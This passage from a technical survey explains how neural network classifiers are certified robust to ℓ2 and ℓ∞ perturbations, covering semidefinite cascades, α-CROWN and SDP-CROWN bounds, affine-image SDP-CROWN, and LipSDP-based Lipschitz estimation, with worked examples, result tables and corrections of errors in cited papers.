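| Semidefinite program | 86.15% | 328.98 |
| Linear, then semidefinite, by input | 86.15% | 168.33 |
| Cone, then semidefinite, by input | 86.15% | 91.86 |
| All three stages, by rival | 86.15% | 70.61 |
| All three stages, by rival, with stepwise constraints | 86.15% | 45.06 |

Both cascades by input and the last method in the table also solve the semidefinite stage in steps. They start with fewer constraints and add others only if the bound is not yet positive. This saves a lot of time because some constraints have little effect. In Maleki and Adibi's tests, a reduced program certified the same 88% of inputs as the full one in 152 minutes instead of 329.

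The fastest cascade takes 86% less time than the semidefinite program alone, but it still takes 45 minutes per image for a network with one hidden layer. Inputs that no stage can certify limit the saving, since each needs at least one run of the slowest program. Cascades can also certify more inputs than the semidefinite program alone, because the semidefinite solver sometimes fails to converge (see the section on checking certificates). In one of Maleki and Adibi's tests, the semidefinite program certified 22% of inputs and the cascade certified 36%.

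## Using semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation

Bound propagation replaces each ReLU with a straight line and substitutes the lines into one another until the bound depends only on the input. It never solves an optimization problem over the whole network, so it runs in seconds where a semidefinite program takes hours. For box perturbations its bounds are good enough to win competitions, but for ℓ2 balls they can be very loose. SDP-CROWN removes much of this looseness by deriving one term of the bound from a semidefinite program.

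### How α-CROWN bounds a margin

α-CROWN works backwards from the margin. Suppose the margin is at least aᵀz + d, where z contains the outputs of one hidden layer. For the last hidden layer, a and d come directly from the weights and biases of the final layer. One step then moves the bound back by a layer:

1. For each neuron with aᵢ ≥ 0, use the lower line zᵢ ≥ αᵢvᵢ, where the slope αᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1.
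2. For each neuron with aᵢ < 0, use the top side of the triangle, zᵢ ≤ uᵢ(vᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).
3. Collect the terms into gᵀv + h, and substitute v = Wx + b, where x contains the previous layer's outputs.

Stable neurons need no bounding line. Propagating back to the input gives a lower bound gᵀx + h on the margin. The minimum of this bound is gᵀx̄ + h − ε‖g‖₁ over a box of radius ε around x̄, and gᵀx̄ + h − ε‖g‖₂ over an ℓ2 ball of the same radius.

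The lines for each unstable neuron depend on a range [l, u] that contains its pre-activation. Interval arithmetic gives a range quickly, but α-CROWN can find a tighter one by treating the pre-activation as the output and running the same backward steps.

The small network from the first section shows why the slope matters. Take z₁ − z₂ over the box of radius 1, where both pre-activations range over [−2, 2]. The two lines give

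z₁ − z₂ ≥ αv₁ − (v₂ + 2)/2 = (α − ½)x₁ + (α + ½)x₂ − 1.

The minimum is −3 with α = 1 and −2 with any α from 0 to ½. The value −2 is exact, because the network outputs z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2 at (1, −1). The earlier method CROWN chose each slope by a rule of thumb, while α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the ascent can stop at any time.

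### Branching, and the 2026 competition

Branching can lower the triangle relaxation's bound of 3 on z₁ + z₂ over the same box, although better slopes cannot. On the half where v₁ ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second is at most (v₂ + 2)/2, so the sum is at most 2. Splitting the other half by the sign of v₂ makes both neurons stable and again gives a bound of 2, so three pieces are enough to prove the exact maximum of 2.

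β-CROWN, the branching version of α-CROWN, also uses the split itself as a constraint. On a piece where v ≥ 0, it subtracts βv from the quantity that it minimises, with β ≥ 0, as in weak duality. For example, minimising x over the interval [−1, 1] gives −1. On the piece x ≥ 0, subtracting βx with β = 1 leaves 0, the correct minimum for that piece.

Two later methods add cutting planes. GCP-CROWN takes them from a mixed-integer solver, and BICCOS infers them from the branches of its own search. The verifier α,β-CROWN includes all of these methods and GenBaB, which handles smooth activations. For smaller networks, it can also solve a mixed-integer program that uses the ranges computed by α-CROWN.

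Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, α-CROWN-style slopes and branching on a graphics processor. Its developers built it in two months with an AI programming tool. PyRAT propagates zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes that record linear dependence between neurons. None of the thirteen tool descriptions mentions a semidefinite program.

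The competition also included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never branches. It came ninth, ahead of four other tools. Its rank may be partly due to coverage, since scores add up over benchmarks and SuperSimple entered all of them, while one lower-ranked tool entered twelve. The competition's robustness tasks perturb inputs within boxes, so the ranking is evidence about ℓ∞ problems but only weak evidence about ℓ2 balls.

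### What α-CROWN loses on a ball

α-CROWN uses an ℓ2 ball correctly in its last step, where it minimises gᵀx + h over the ball itself. The loss occurs earlier, when it chooses the lines. Each line has to hold over a range for one neuron, and together the ranges form a box. The smallest box around a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners at distance √n·ρ from the centre. The lines therefore have to remain valid at points up to √n times too far away.

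On the unit disc, the small network's pre-activations range over [−√2, √2]. The upper lines give z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 2.414, although the true maximum is 2. These ranges are exact, so we cannot reduce the bound by tightening them. The extra 0.414 arises because the lines allow for v₁ = v₂ = √2, which would require x₁ = √2, outside the disc.

### Deriving the SDP-CROWN bound

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, keep α-CROWN's backward steps but choose the constant h for a ball instead of a box. Suppose that the pre-activations v of a layer lie within distance ρ of a centre v̂. The aim is to find an h with

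aᵀReLU(v) ≥ gᵀv + h

throughout the ball. Since ρ² − ‖v − v̂‖² is nonnegative there, weak duality with the multiplier λ/2 gives

aᵀReLU(v) − gᵀv ≥ aᵀReLU(v) − gᵀv − (λ/2)(ρ² − ‖v − v̂‖²).

Expanding the square turns the right-hand side into a constant plus one term per neuron:

−(λ/2)(ρ² − ‖v̂‖²) + Σᵢ [aᵢReLU(vᵢ) − (gᵢ + λv̂ᵢ)vᵢ + (λ/2)vᵢ²].

Each neuron now has its own minimisation. For vᵢ = t ≥ 0 the term is (aᵢ − gᵢ − λv̂ᵢ)t + λt²/2, and for vᵢ = −t ≤ 0 it is (gᵢ + λv̂ᵢ)t + λt²/2. An expression pt + λt²/2 with t ≥ 0 has minimum 0 if p ≥ 0 and −p²/(2λ) if p < 0. The smallest value of the whole term is therefore −φᵢ²/(2λ), where

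φᵢ = min(aᵢ − gᵢ − λv̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λv̂ᵢ, 0).

Adding up the neurons gives Theorem 4.1 of the paper:

h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖v̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ].

This holds for every λ > 0 and every vector g. Chiu and colleagues derive it from a semidefinite program that splits each vᵢ into a positive and a negative part and gives each neuron a 3 × 3 matrix. Only the ball constraint connects the neurons, and it needs one multiplier, so the method adds only one number per layer to α-CROWN.

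To apply the formula in deeper layers, SDP-CROWN needs a ball containing each layer's pre-activations. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, and a weight matrix W multiplies it by at most ‖W‖. Each ball can therefore be centred on the pre-activations at the original input, with a radius of ε times the norms of the weight matrices up to that layer. The paper's appendix leaves out the ReLUs and gives the centre as a product of weight matrices applied to the input, so the ball can be wrong. For example, if the original input is −1, ε = 0.1 and both weights are 1, the second pre-activation is 0 for every allowed input, but the printed formula places it within 0.1 of −1.

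### A ball in 100 dimensions

The true minimum of −Σᵢ ReLU(xᵢ) over the unit ball in 100 dimensions is −10, because the coordinates of a unit vector add up to at most √100 = 10, and they reach that sum when every xᵢ = 0.1.

For the box-based bound, each xᵢ ranges over [−1, 1], so ReLU(xᵢ) ≤ (xᵢ + 1)/2. Adding these up gives

−Σᵢ ReLU(xᵢ) ≥ −½Σᵢxᵢ − 50.

The first term is at least −5 on the ball, so the bound is −55.

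SDP-CROWN keeps the slope gᵢ = −½. The centre is 0 and every aᵢ is −1, so φᵢ = −½ and ‖φ‖² = 25. With λ = 5,

h = −½(5 + 25/5) = −5.

The bound is now −5 − 5 = −10, which is exact. Other multipliers also give valid bounds, such as −18 for λ = 1 and −11.25 for λ = 10.

The constant improves from −50 to −5, a factor of √100, and the whole bound improves by a factor of 5.5. For any ball centred at zero, the best λ gives h = −ρ‖φ‖₂, while the box gives −ρ‖φ‖₁. The ratio of the box constant to h is √n when all the φᵢ have the same size, and 1 when only one of them is nonzero. Chiu and colleagues prove that no larger h is valid for such a ball, so the semidefinite step adds no looseness in this case.

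The same formula is exact for the two-neuron network on the unit disc. The weight matrix has norm √2, so the pre-activations lie in a disc of radius √2. With slopes of −½, the offset is −√2 × ‖(½, ½)‖₂ = −1. The linear part is −x₁, which is at least −1 on the unit disc. Adding the two gives −(z₁ + z₂) ≥ −2, so z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, compared with α-CROWN's bound of 2.414.

When the centre is not zero, the new constant can be worse than the old one. For a single neuron on [−1, 3] with slope −0.75, the triangle gives an offset of −0.75, but the formula gives at best −0.875. The paper's appendix extends the derivation to combine the box with the ball by adding the triangle's top side, with a multiplier τᵢ for each neuron.

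Chiu and colleagues also work through a network with two hidden layers, where their bound is −√2 and bound propagation gives −2. Their bound is tighter only because the ranges were computed with interval arithmetic. Backward steps would give ranges of [−√2, √2] for the second layer, and bound propagation would then also reach −√2.

### Results on ℓ2 perturbations

Chiu and colleagues tested nine networks on the first 200 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They retrained every network to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit change in the input. The table gives verified accuracy and mean time per image for four of the networks. "Layer norms" is a baseline that bounds the change in the margin by multiplying the norms of the layers, and its times are for computing that product once. BICCOS had a limit of 300 seconds.

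| Network and radius | Survived attack | α-CROWN | BICCOS | Layer norms | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 54% | 1.5%, 1.2 s | 38%, 198 s | 29%, 0.02 s | 32.5%, 2.5 s |
| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 84% | 0%, 66 s | 0%, 304 s | 77%, 1 s | 79.5%, 88 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C, 24/255 | 47% | 24.5%, 5.8 s | 36%, 101 s | 36.5%, 0.2 s | 42.5%, 10 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5%, 47 s | 6.0%, 282 s | 47.5%, 1.2 s | 63.5%, 73 s |

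The last network has about 65,000 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, and 2.47 million parameters. α-CROWN certified 2.5% of the images and BICCOS 6.0%, while the product of layer norms certified 47.5%. This baseline doesn't account for which neurons are on or off, so its lead shows how much precision the other two methods lose by using boxes. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%, nine percentage points below the attack limit.

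The regularisation favours both the baseline and SDP-CROWN, since both multiply layer norms. It also lowers accuracy; ConvLarge has an unperturbed accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10. On MLP, the small MNIST network in the first row, branching did better than SDP-CROWN but took about 80 times as long.

MLP is also the only network on which Chiu and colleagues could run a full semidefinite method, the low-rank one from the previous section. It certified 53% of the images in about 0.3 hours each, so SDP-CROWN is much looser than a full semidefinite program on this network. The 53% is doubtful, because a 2026 follow-up that reports using the same settings found that attacks leave only 50.5% of the images correctly classified for this network and radius. If the images are the same, one of the two figures must be wrong.

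### Why large Lipschitz constants weaken the bound

The follow-up paper, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examines networks without Lipschitz regularisation. Two of the MNIST networks have the same architecture, but the product of the layer norms is 1.14 in the regularised network and 1,132 in the one with ordinary training. The product limits the movement of the scores to 0.34 in the regularised network, tested at radius 0.3, and to 170 in the other, tested at radius 0.15. A ball of radius 170 barely constrains the scores, so the formula falls back on the box.

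Part of the problem is that a ball is the wrong shape. A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a stretched and rotated ellipsoid. The 2025 paper illustrates this with the pre-activations

v₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, v₂ = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂,

for x in the unit disc. They fill an ellipse with semiaxes 1.618 and 0.618, so the smallest disc around it has radius 1.618. (The paper prints 1.53, which is too small, since v₂ alone reaches 1.58.) An ellipse whose axes follow the coordinate directions fits better. The rule in both papers for choosing one gives the semiaxes 0.851 and 1.902, but the area is still 1.6 times that of the true ellipse. The narrower the true ellipse and the more it tilts, the worse the fit becomes.

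Chiu and colleagues call this excess geometric loss. A second kind, functional loss, comes from the line itself. SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from α-CROWN, which chooses them for a box, and a different slope may be better when the set is smaller than the box.

The table gives the upper bounds on z₁ + z₂ for this example, where the true maximum is 2.

| Set that contains (v₁, v₂) | Slopes | Bound |
|---|---|---|
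| Box | ½ and ½ | 2.144 |
| Disc | ½ and ½ | 2.144 |
| Axis-aligned ellipse | ½ and ½ | 2.042 |
| Axis-aligned ellipse | 0.3 and ½ | 2.028 |
| True ellipse | ½ and ½ | 2 |

### Keeping the rotated ellipsoid

The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the true ellipsoid by describing it through the weights. Let the layer's inputs be x = x̂ + Du, where D is a diagonal matrix of semiaxes and ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The pre-activations are then v = v̂ + WDu. Instead of one multiplier for the whole layer, each neuron j gets its own λⱼ > 0. The weighted sum of squares becomes

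Σⱼ λⱼ(vⱼ − v̂ⱼ)² = uᵀMu, where M = DWᵀΛWD

and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the λⱼ. If σ is at least as large as every eigenvalue of M, the sum is at most σ. Repeating the earlier derivation with this constraint gives

h = −½[σ + Σⱼ(φⱼ²/λⱼ − λⱼv̂ⱼ²)],

where φⱼ has the same form as before but uses λⱼ. Setting every λⱼ equal to λ and σ = λ‖WD‖² returns the bound for a ball of radius ‖WD‖. The full theorem has further multipliers that add the box and the axis-aligned ellipsoid.

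The difficulty is the condition on σ. It requires the matrix σI − M to be positive semidefinite, and M has a row for every input of the layer. Enforcing this at every step would mean solving a large semidefinite program each time. Chiu and colleagues replace it with diagonal dominance, a condition that needs only sums of entries. For any positive numbers lᵢ, every eigenvalue of M is at most

maxᵢ [Mᵢᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|],

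so this value is a valid σ. The optimiser chooses the lᵢ along with the multipliers and the slopes, which are now free as well.

The choice of l can greatly affect how tight σ is. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) has largest eigenvalue 5. With l = (1, 1), the row sums are 6 and 3, so σ = 6. With l = (2, 1), both scaled row sums are 5, so σ equals the largest eigenvalue. Scaling can't always remove the error, because the formula ignores the signs of the entries. A 3 × 3 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere has largest eigenvalue 1.5, but no choice of l gives a σ below 2.

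In the example above, diagonal dominance loses nothing. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 1/3, M is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 1/3, so σ = 1. With slopes of −½, both φⱼ are −½, and

h = −½[1 + ¼ + ¾] = −1.

The linear part is again −x₁ ≥ −1, so z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.

Convolutional layers suit the method because most entries of M are zero. Two input pixels interact only if some convolution window covers both. With 4 × 4 windows, a pixel in an MNIST image interacts with at most 49 of the 784 positions, including its own. The program computes only those entries, in parallel on a graphics processor.

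Affine-image SDP-CROWN can also replace the bound computation in α,β-CROWN's branching. Each split adds its own β, and each piece starts from the multipliers of the piece it came from. The λⱼ and lᵢ stay fixed at their values from before the first split, so the program computes the term with M, which is slow to compute, only once.

### Results without Lipschitz regularisation

In their 2026 paper, Chiu and colleagues tested five networks trained without Lipschitz regularisation, with products of layer norms between 325 and 1,132. "Normal" means ordinary training and "attack" means training against adversarial examples. CNN-A-Adv and CNN-A-Adv4, in the last rows, are also attack-trained. Each branching method had 150 seconds per image.

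| Network and radius | Survived attack | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST normal, 0.15 | 98% | 30.5%, 112 s | 42%, 8.4 s | 69%, 10.1 s | 86.5%, 26.7 s |
| MNIST attack, 0.25 | 98.5% | 3.5%, 147 s | 33%, 7.8 s | 90.5%, 4.4 s | 96.5%, 7.0 s |
| CIFAR-10 normal, 8/255 | 75.5% | 25%, 104 s | 34.5%, 7.4 s | 51.5%, 21.1 s | 61.5%, 40.3 s |
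| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5% | 13.5%, 123 s | 9%, 8.0 s | 39.5%, 24.6 s | 49%, 49.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 53% | 13.5%, 116 s | 14.5%, 7.3 s | 37.5%, 20.9 s | 42%, 43.0 s |

α-CROWN certified at most 5% on any of these networks, β-CROWN stayed within one point of BICCOS, and the product of layer norms certified nothing. Compared with the best earlier method on each network, affine-image SDP-CROWN gained between 17 and 57.5 percentage points without branching, and between 27 and 63.5 with it.

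Weak baselines are unlikely to explain gains of this size. Huan Zhang, a co-author of both papers, also advises the team that develops α,β-CROWN, and the original SDP-CROWN ran with its box extension. The comparison omits GCP-CROWN because, according to the paper, it cannot generate proper cuts for ℓ2 perturbations.

On these five networks, the method used the rotated ellipsoid only for the first layer, where the set of possible pre-activations is exactly an ellipsoid if the input set is an ℓ2 ball. After the first ReLU, the set is no longer an ellipsoid, and errors from earlier layers carry over. The gains therefore come from describing one layer exactly and from leaving the slopes free. When the changes were tested one at a time, each added to the last, freeing the slopes tightened the bounds, the rotated ellipsoid tightened them further, and optimising the scaling l gave the tightest bounds.

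On the nine regularised networks, the method gained between 2 and 11.5 points over SDP-CROWN. Both used the same balls, so the improvement comes from better lines. On the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge network, verified accuracy rose from 63.5% to 66.5% at 7.7 seconds per image, and to 70.5% with branching at 14.3 seconds per image. The upper limit set by attacks is 72.5%.

Certifying ordinary networks matters because regularisation lowers accuracy. The regularised MNIST network with a layer-norm product of 1.14 classifies 87.5% of unperturbed images correctly, so its verified accuracy cannot exceed that at any radius. An attack-trained network with the same layers classifies 98.5% correctly, and affine-image SDP-CROWN with branching certifies 96.5% at radius 0.25. The largest remaining gaps are on CIFAR-10, where the certified share for the unregularised networks is 11 to 14.5 percentage points below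 the attack limit. The method supports only ReLU activations so far, and none of the networks tested has pooling layers.

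## Certifying through a Lipschitz constant

The methods so far build a new proof for every input. The alternative is to bound once how fast the scores can change anywhere, so that certifying an input takes only a forward pass and a division. A number L is a Lipschitz bound for a network f in the ℓ2 norm if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − y‖₂ for all inputs x and y.

The smallest such L is the network's Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so practical methods compute an upper bound instead, and any upper bound gives valid certificates.

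### From a constant to a certified radius

Let m be the smallest margin at the original input. Before a rival class can win, the vector of scores has to reach a point where the rival's score equals the correct one. The shortest way there lowers the correct score by m/2 and raises the rival's by m/2, which is a distance of m/√2. A perturbation of size ε moves the scores by at most Lε, so the class cannot change as long as

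ε < m/(√2 L).

A sharper version bounds each score difference directly. If Lⱼ is a Lipschitz bound for the difference between the correct score and rival j's score, the certified radius is the smallest value of (margin against j)/Lⱼ over all rivals j. The best Lⱼ is at most √2 L and can be much smaller.

In the small network with c = 2.5, class B's score changes fastest when both neurons are on. The score is then 2x₁, so L = 2. At the input (0.5, 0.2) the margin is 1.5, and the general formula certifies a radius of 1.5/(2√2) ≈ 0.53. The margin also has Lipschitz constant 2, so the direct version certifies a radius of 1.5/2 = 0.75. This radius is exact, because the scores are equal at (1.25, 0.2), which is 0.75 from the input. The general formula gives a radius smaller by a factor of √2 because it allows for a change in class A's score, which is constant in this network.

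The direct version needs one constant for each pair of classes, which means 45 constants for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand. However, each constant applies to every input.

The simplest way to certify against ℓ∞ perturbations of n inputs is to use the ℓ2 ball that contains the ℓ∞ box, which divides the certified radius by √n. For MNIST images, this factor is 28.

### LipSDP for one hidden layer

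*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* introduces LipSDP, which applies the S-procedure to the differences between two inputs. Write Δx for the difference between the inputs, and Δv and Δz for the resulting differences in pre-activations and outputs. The biases cancel, so Δv = W₀Δx, where W₀ contains the weights of the hidden layer. If every chord of the activation has a slope between α and β, each neuron satisfies

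(Δz − αΔv)(Δz − βΔv) ≤ 0.

This is an incremental quadratic constraint. For slopes between 0 and 1 it becomes Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

Give neuron i a multiplier tᵢ ≥ 0, and let T be the diagonal matrix of these multipliers. With output weights W₁, LipSDP minimises ρ subject to the condition that the matrix with block rows

(−ρI, W₀ᵀT), (TW₀, −2T + W₁ᵀW₁)

has no positive eigenvalue. Evaluating its quadratic form at (Δx, Δz) gives

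‖Δf‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2Σᵢ tᵢΔzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≤ 0.

The sum is nonnegative, so ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² and L = √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. No perturbation set appears in the program.

For the small network, t₁ = t₂ = 2 and ρ = 4 work, as one can check by expanding the identity

4‖Δx‖² − (Δz₁ + Δz₂)² = 4Σᵢ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) + (2Δx₁ − Δz₁ − Δz₂)² + 2(Δx₂ − Δz₁ + Δz₂)² + 2Δx₂².

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so L = 2. Here LipSDP does no better than the product of the layer norms, √2 × √2 = 2. It does better on an example that Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, built to approximate a cosine. Apart from a constant, their network is

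f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1).

The product of the norms is again 2. But the two neurons have opposite signs in the output, so changing the input by Δx changes the output by (s₁ − s₂)Δx for some slopes s₁ and s₂ between 0 and 1. The output therefore changes by at most |Δx|. LipSDP gives this bound, L = 1, with both multipliers equal to 1. The true Lipschitz constant is about 0.93.

LipSDP's condition always has a solution. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) argues this using T = ½‖W₁‖²I, but that choice can fail. For the network f(x) = ReLU(x), the resulting matrix has rows (−ρ, ½) and (½, 0), and so has a positive eigenvalue for every ρ. Doubling T fixes the proof and gives L = ‖W₀‖‖W₁‖, so LipSDP's optimal bound is never larger than the product of the norms.

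For the sigmoid, using the slope range [0, ¼] instead of [0, 1] divides the Lipschitz bound by 4 for every hidden layer, so with three hidden layers the certified radius becomes 64 times as large.

### Why coupling neurons fails here

LipSDP originally also coupled different neurons, by applying the coupling constraint for a single input to the differences between two inputs:

(Δz₁ − Δz₂)² ≤ (Δz₁ − Δz₂)(Δv₁ − Δv₂).

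This is false. Suppose the pre-activations of two ReLUs rise from (1, −2) to (2, −1). Both rise by 1, so Δv₁ − Δv₂ = 0. The first neuron is on, so its output rises by 1, while the second is off and its output stays at 0. The inequality then becomes 1 ≤ 0. The single-input constraint still holds at each input, with 1 ≤ 3 before the change and 4 ≤ 6 after it.

The original proof wrongly treats the two neurons as one repeated function. It fixes the starting pre-activation v and considers the change in output, φ(v + δ) − φ(v), as a function of δ. This function has slopes in the right range, but it depends on v, so neurons that start at different points have different functions. The coupling constraint requires these functions to be the same.

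Pauli and colleagues reported the error and showed that it can produce false certificates. In their cosine example, both pre-activations change by the same amount, so the coupling constraint forces Δz₁ = Δz₂. The "proof" then concludes that the output never changes, and it accepts any positive L, however small. (They also give a ReLU counterexample with the value −2. The numbers they print actually give −3, which refutes the lemma just as well.)

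The original paper describes three variants of LipSDP, and the error affects only one.

| Variant | Multipliers for n neurons in ℓ hidden layers | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Network | One per neuron and one per pair | No |
| LipSDP-Neuron | n | Yes |
| LipSDP-Layer | ℓ | Yes |

In one of the original experiments, the LipSDP-Network bound changed as more pairs were coupled, but any decrease is not evidence of a tighter valid bound. Later work uses diagonal multipliers; examples are *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) and *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026).

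### What the valid version leaves out

With diagonal multipliers, LipSDP allows each neuron's slope to vary independently. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for example, equals x and has Lipschitz constant 1. One of its two neurons is off whenever the other is on, but LipSDP allows both slopes to be 1 at once. The output would then change by 2Δx, so LipSDP cannot prove a bound below 2.

The same problem affects MaxMin, an activation that sorts pairs of values. It never increases the distance between two inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. MaxMin can be written with two ReLUs, one on when x₁ > x₂ and the other when x₂ > x₁. Pauli and colleagues show that the ReLU constraints then give ρ = 2, or L = √2. The relaxation allows both ReLUs to be on at the same time, in which case both outputs would follow x₁.

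Constraints on the whole pair replace the ReLU description, using the facts that sorting preserves the pair's sum and never increases distances. These joint constraints are valid because they describe how the pair's outputs change together and do not rely on two separate neurons behaving alike. For MaxMin, the resulting program has as many multipliers as LipSDP-Neuron.

In the original LipSDP paper's tests on MNIST networks with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods, and its bounds were close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. LipSDP cannot prove a bound below this norm because it treats the slopes as independent, so the results show that the multipliers were nearly optimal, but not that the bounds were close to the true Lipschitz constants. The paper treats the norm as a lower bound on the true constant and concludes that LipSDP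 is nearly exact, but the norm can exceed the true constant because it describes the network with every neuron on, which may not happen at any input. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the norm is 2 and the true constant is 1.

### Deeper and larger networks

For several hidden layers, LipSDP stacks every layer's constraints. In *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022) write the condition in a form that shows its structure. For two hidden layers with diagonal multiplier matrices T₁ and T₂, it requires the following matrix to be positive semidefinite.

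| | Δx | Δz₁ | Δz₂ | Δf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δx | L²I | −W₀ᵀT₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Δz₁ | −T₁W₀ | 2T₁ | −W₁ᵀT₂ | 0 |
| Δz₂ | 0 | −T₂W₁ | 2T₂ | −W₂ᵀ |
| Δf | 0 | 0 | −W₂ | I |

Here Δz₁ and Δz₂ are the output differences of whole layers. Only neighbouring layers share a nonzero block, so one can eliminate the layers in order. Starting from the input, compute

M₁ = 2T₁ − T₁W₀W₀ᵀT₁/L²,
M₂ = 2T₂ − T₂W₁M₁⁻¹W₁ᵀT₂.

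If M₁ and M₂ have only positive eigenvalues and I − W₂M₂⁻¹W₂ᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, then L is a valid bound on the Lipschitz constant. For ReLU(ReLU(x)), all the weights are 1. With L = 1 and both multipliers equal to 1, M₁ and M₂ are 1 and I − W₂M₂⁻¹W₂ᵀ is 0, so the conditions hold and the bound equals the exact constant.

The original LipSDP solved the large program directly. With one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took 735 seconds and LipSDP-Layer took 473. For deeper networks, the original paper splits the network into pieces, bounds each piece separately and multiplies the bounds. On a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons, split into pieces of five layers, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer about 4. This computation runs once per network, not once per input. But multiplying the bounds also multiplies their errors, so if each of the 100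 pieces had a bound 5% too large, the product would be about 130 times too large.

Recent estimators avoid the large matrix without cutting the network into independent pieces. *ECLipsE* (2024) starts from LipSDP's matrix and solves a sequence of small programs, each as large as one layer's weight matrix. In a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron uses a 1,784 × 1,784 matrix, while the largest weight matrix is 500 × 784. This reduction in size grows with depth. The bound can be looser than LipSDP's because *ECLipsE* fixes the multipliers of early layers before considering all the later ones.

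*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead uses analytical solutions of a matrix inequality, so it needs no semidefinite solver. Any formula whose multipliers satisfy the inequality gives a valid bound. One simple choice is Tₖ = τₖI, with τ₁ = L²/‖W₀‖² and τ₂ = τ₁/‖W₁‖². Substituting these into the elimination above gives back the product of the norms, but some other formulas give tighter bounds.

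Convolutional layers allow a different way to reduce the size of the problem, because they apply the same small filter at every position. For one-dimensional signals such as audio, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2022), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*, describe the filter as a system that moves along the signal and stores the last few values. For a filter of width 3 with 16 input and 16 output channels, their matrix condition is 64 by 64, whatever the length of the signal. Writing out the same layer in full for a signal of length 1,000 would involve 16,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs. The compact form uses one multiplier per channel instead of one per neuron, which can loosen the bound.

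In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) extend this to images and combine it with a layer-by-layer recursion. For networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report better scaling than earlier semidefinite methods and significantly lower bounds than the product of the norms. Both comparisons are with other upper bounds, so they do not show how far the new bounds are from the true constants.

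### When one global constant is too crude

Even the exact Lipschitz constant can give a poor certificate, because it depends on the steepest part of the network, however far that part is from the input. The one-input network from the first section has the margin 0.5 − s(x), where s is zero except for a narrow spike between 0.89 and 0.91. At x = 0, the nearest point with margin zero is x = 0.895. But the slope inside the spike is 100, so a global constant can certify a radius of at most 0.5/100 = 0.005.

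| Bound on the slope of the margin | Value | Certified radius at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the norms | 424 | 0.0012 |
| LipSDP | 200 | 0.0025 |
| True global constant | 100 | 0.005 |
| Local constant on [−0.89, 0.89] | 0 | 0.89 |

LipSDP's value of 200 comes from the multipliers 2, 4 and 2. It is twice the true constant because the relaxation allows the middle neuron to be on while the other two are off.

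Training can reduce this problem by keeping the constant small everywhere. For fixed multipliers and a smallest slope of 0, one can rewrite LipSDP's condition to be linear in the weights. Pauli and colleagues use this to enforce a chosen Lipschitz bound throughout training, but note that a tighter bound generally worsens the fit. The previous section's experiments did not use such training, and the product of the norms certified no images in them, though LipSDP might have certified some.

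### Local constants

Hashemi and colleagues bound the slope only over a region around the input, using each neuron's local slope range, as described in the section on smooth activations. For stable ReLUs, the constraint becomes an equality, Δz = Δv or Δz = 0, while unstable ReLUs keep the full range from 0 to 1. Each neuron has its own multiplier, with no coupling between neurons, so the error in LipSDP-Network does not affect this method.

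A local Lipschitz constant is valid only inside the region used to compute it. Let L(ε) be a bound on the constant over the box of radius ε, and let n be the number of inputs. The certified ℓ∞ radius is the smaller of ε and m/(√(2n) L(ε)). Increasing ε raises the first limit but can lower the second by increasing L(ε), so Hashemi and colleagues search for the ε at which the two are equal.

They report one MNIST example, using a network with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons that had been trained for robustness at radius 0.05. The image's smallest margin was 15.76.

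| | Lipschitz bound | Certified ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 14.38 | 0.0277 |
| Local | 6.75 | 0.0589 |

The local bound more than doubles the certified radius, which then exceeds the training radius. This result is for one image, so it does not show how much verified accuracy would improve. In their tests on random tanh networks, the local bound approached the global one as the region grew, so the advantage is greatest for small perturbations.

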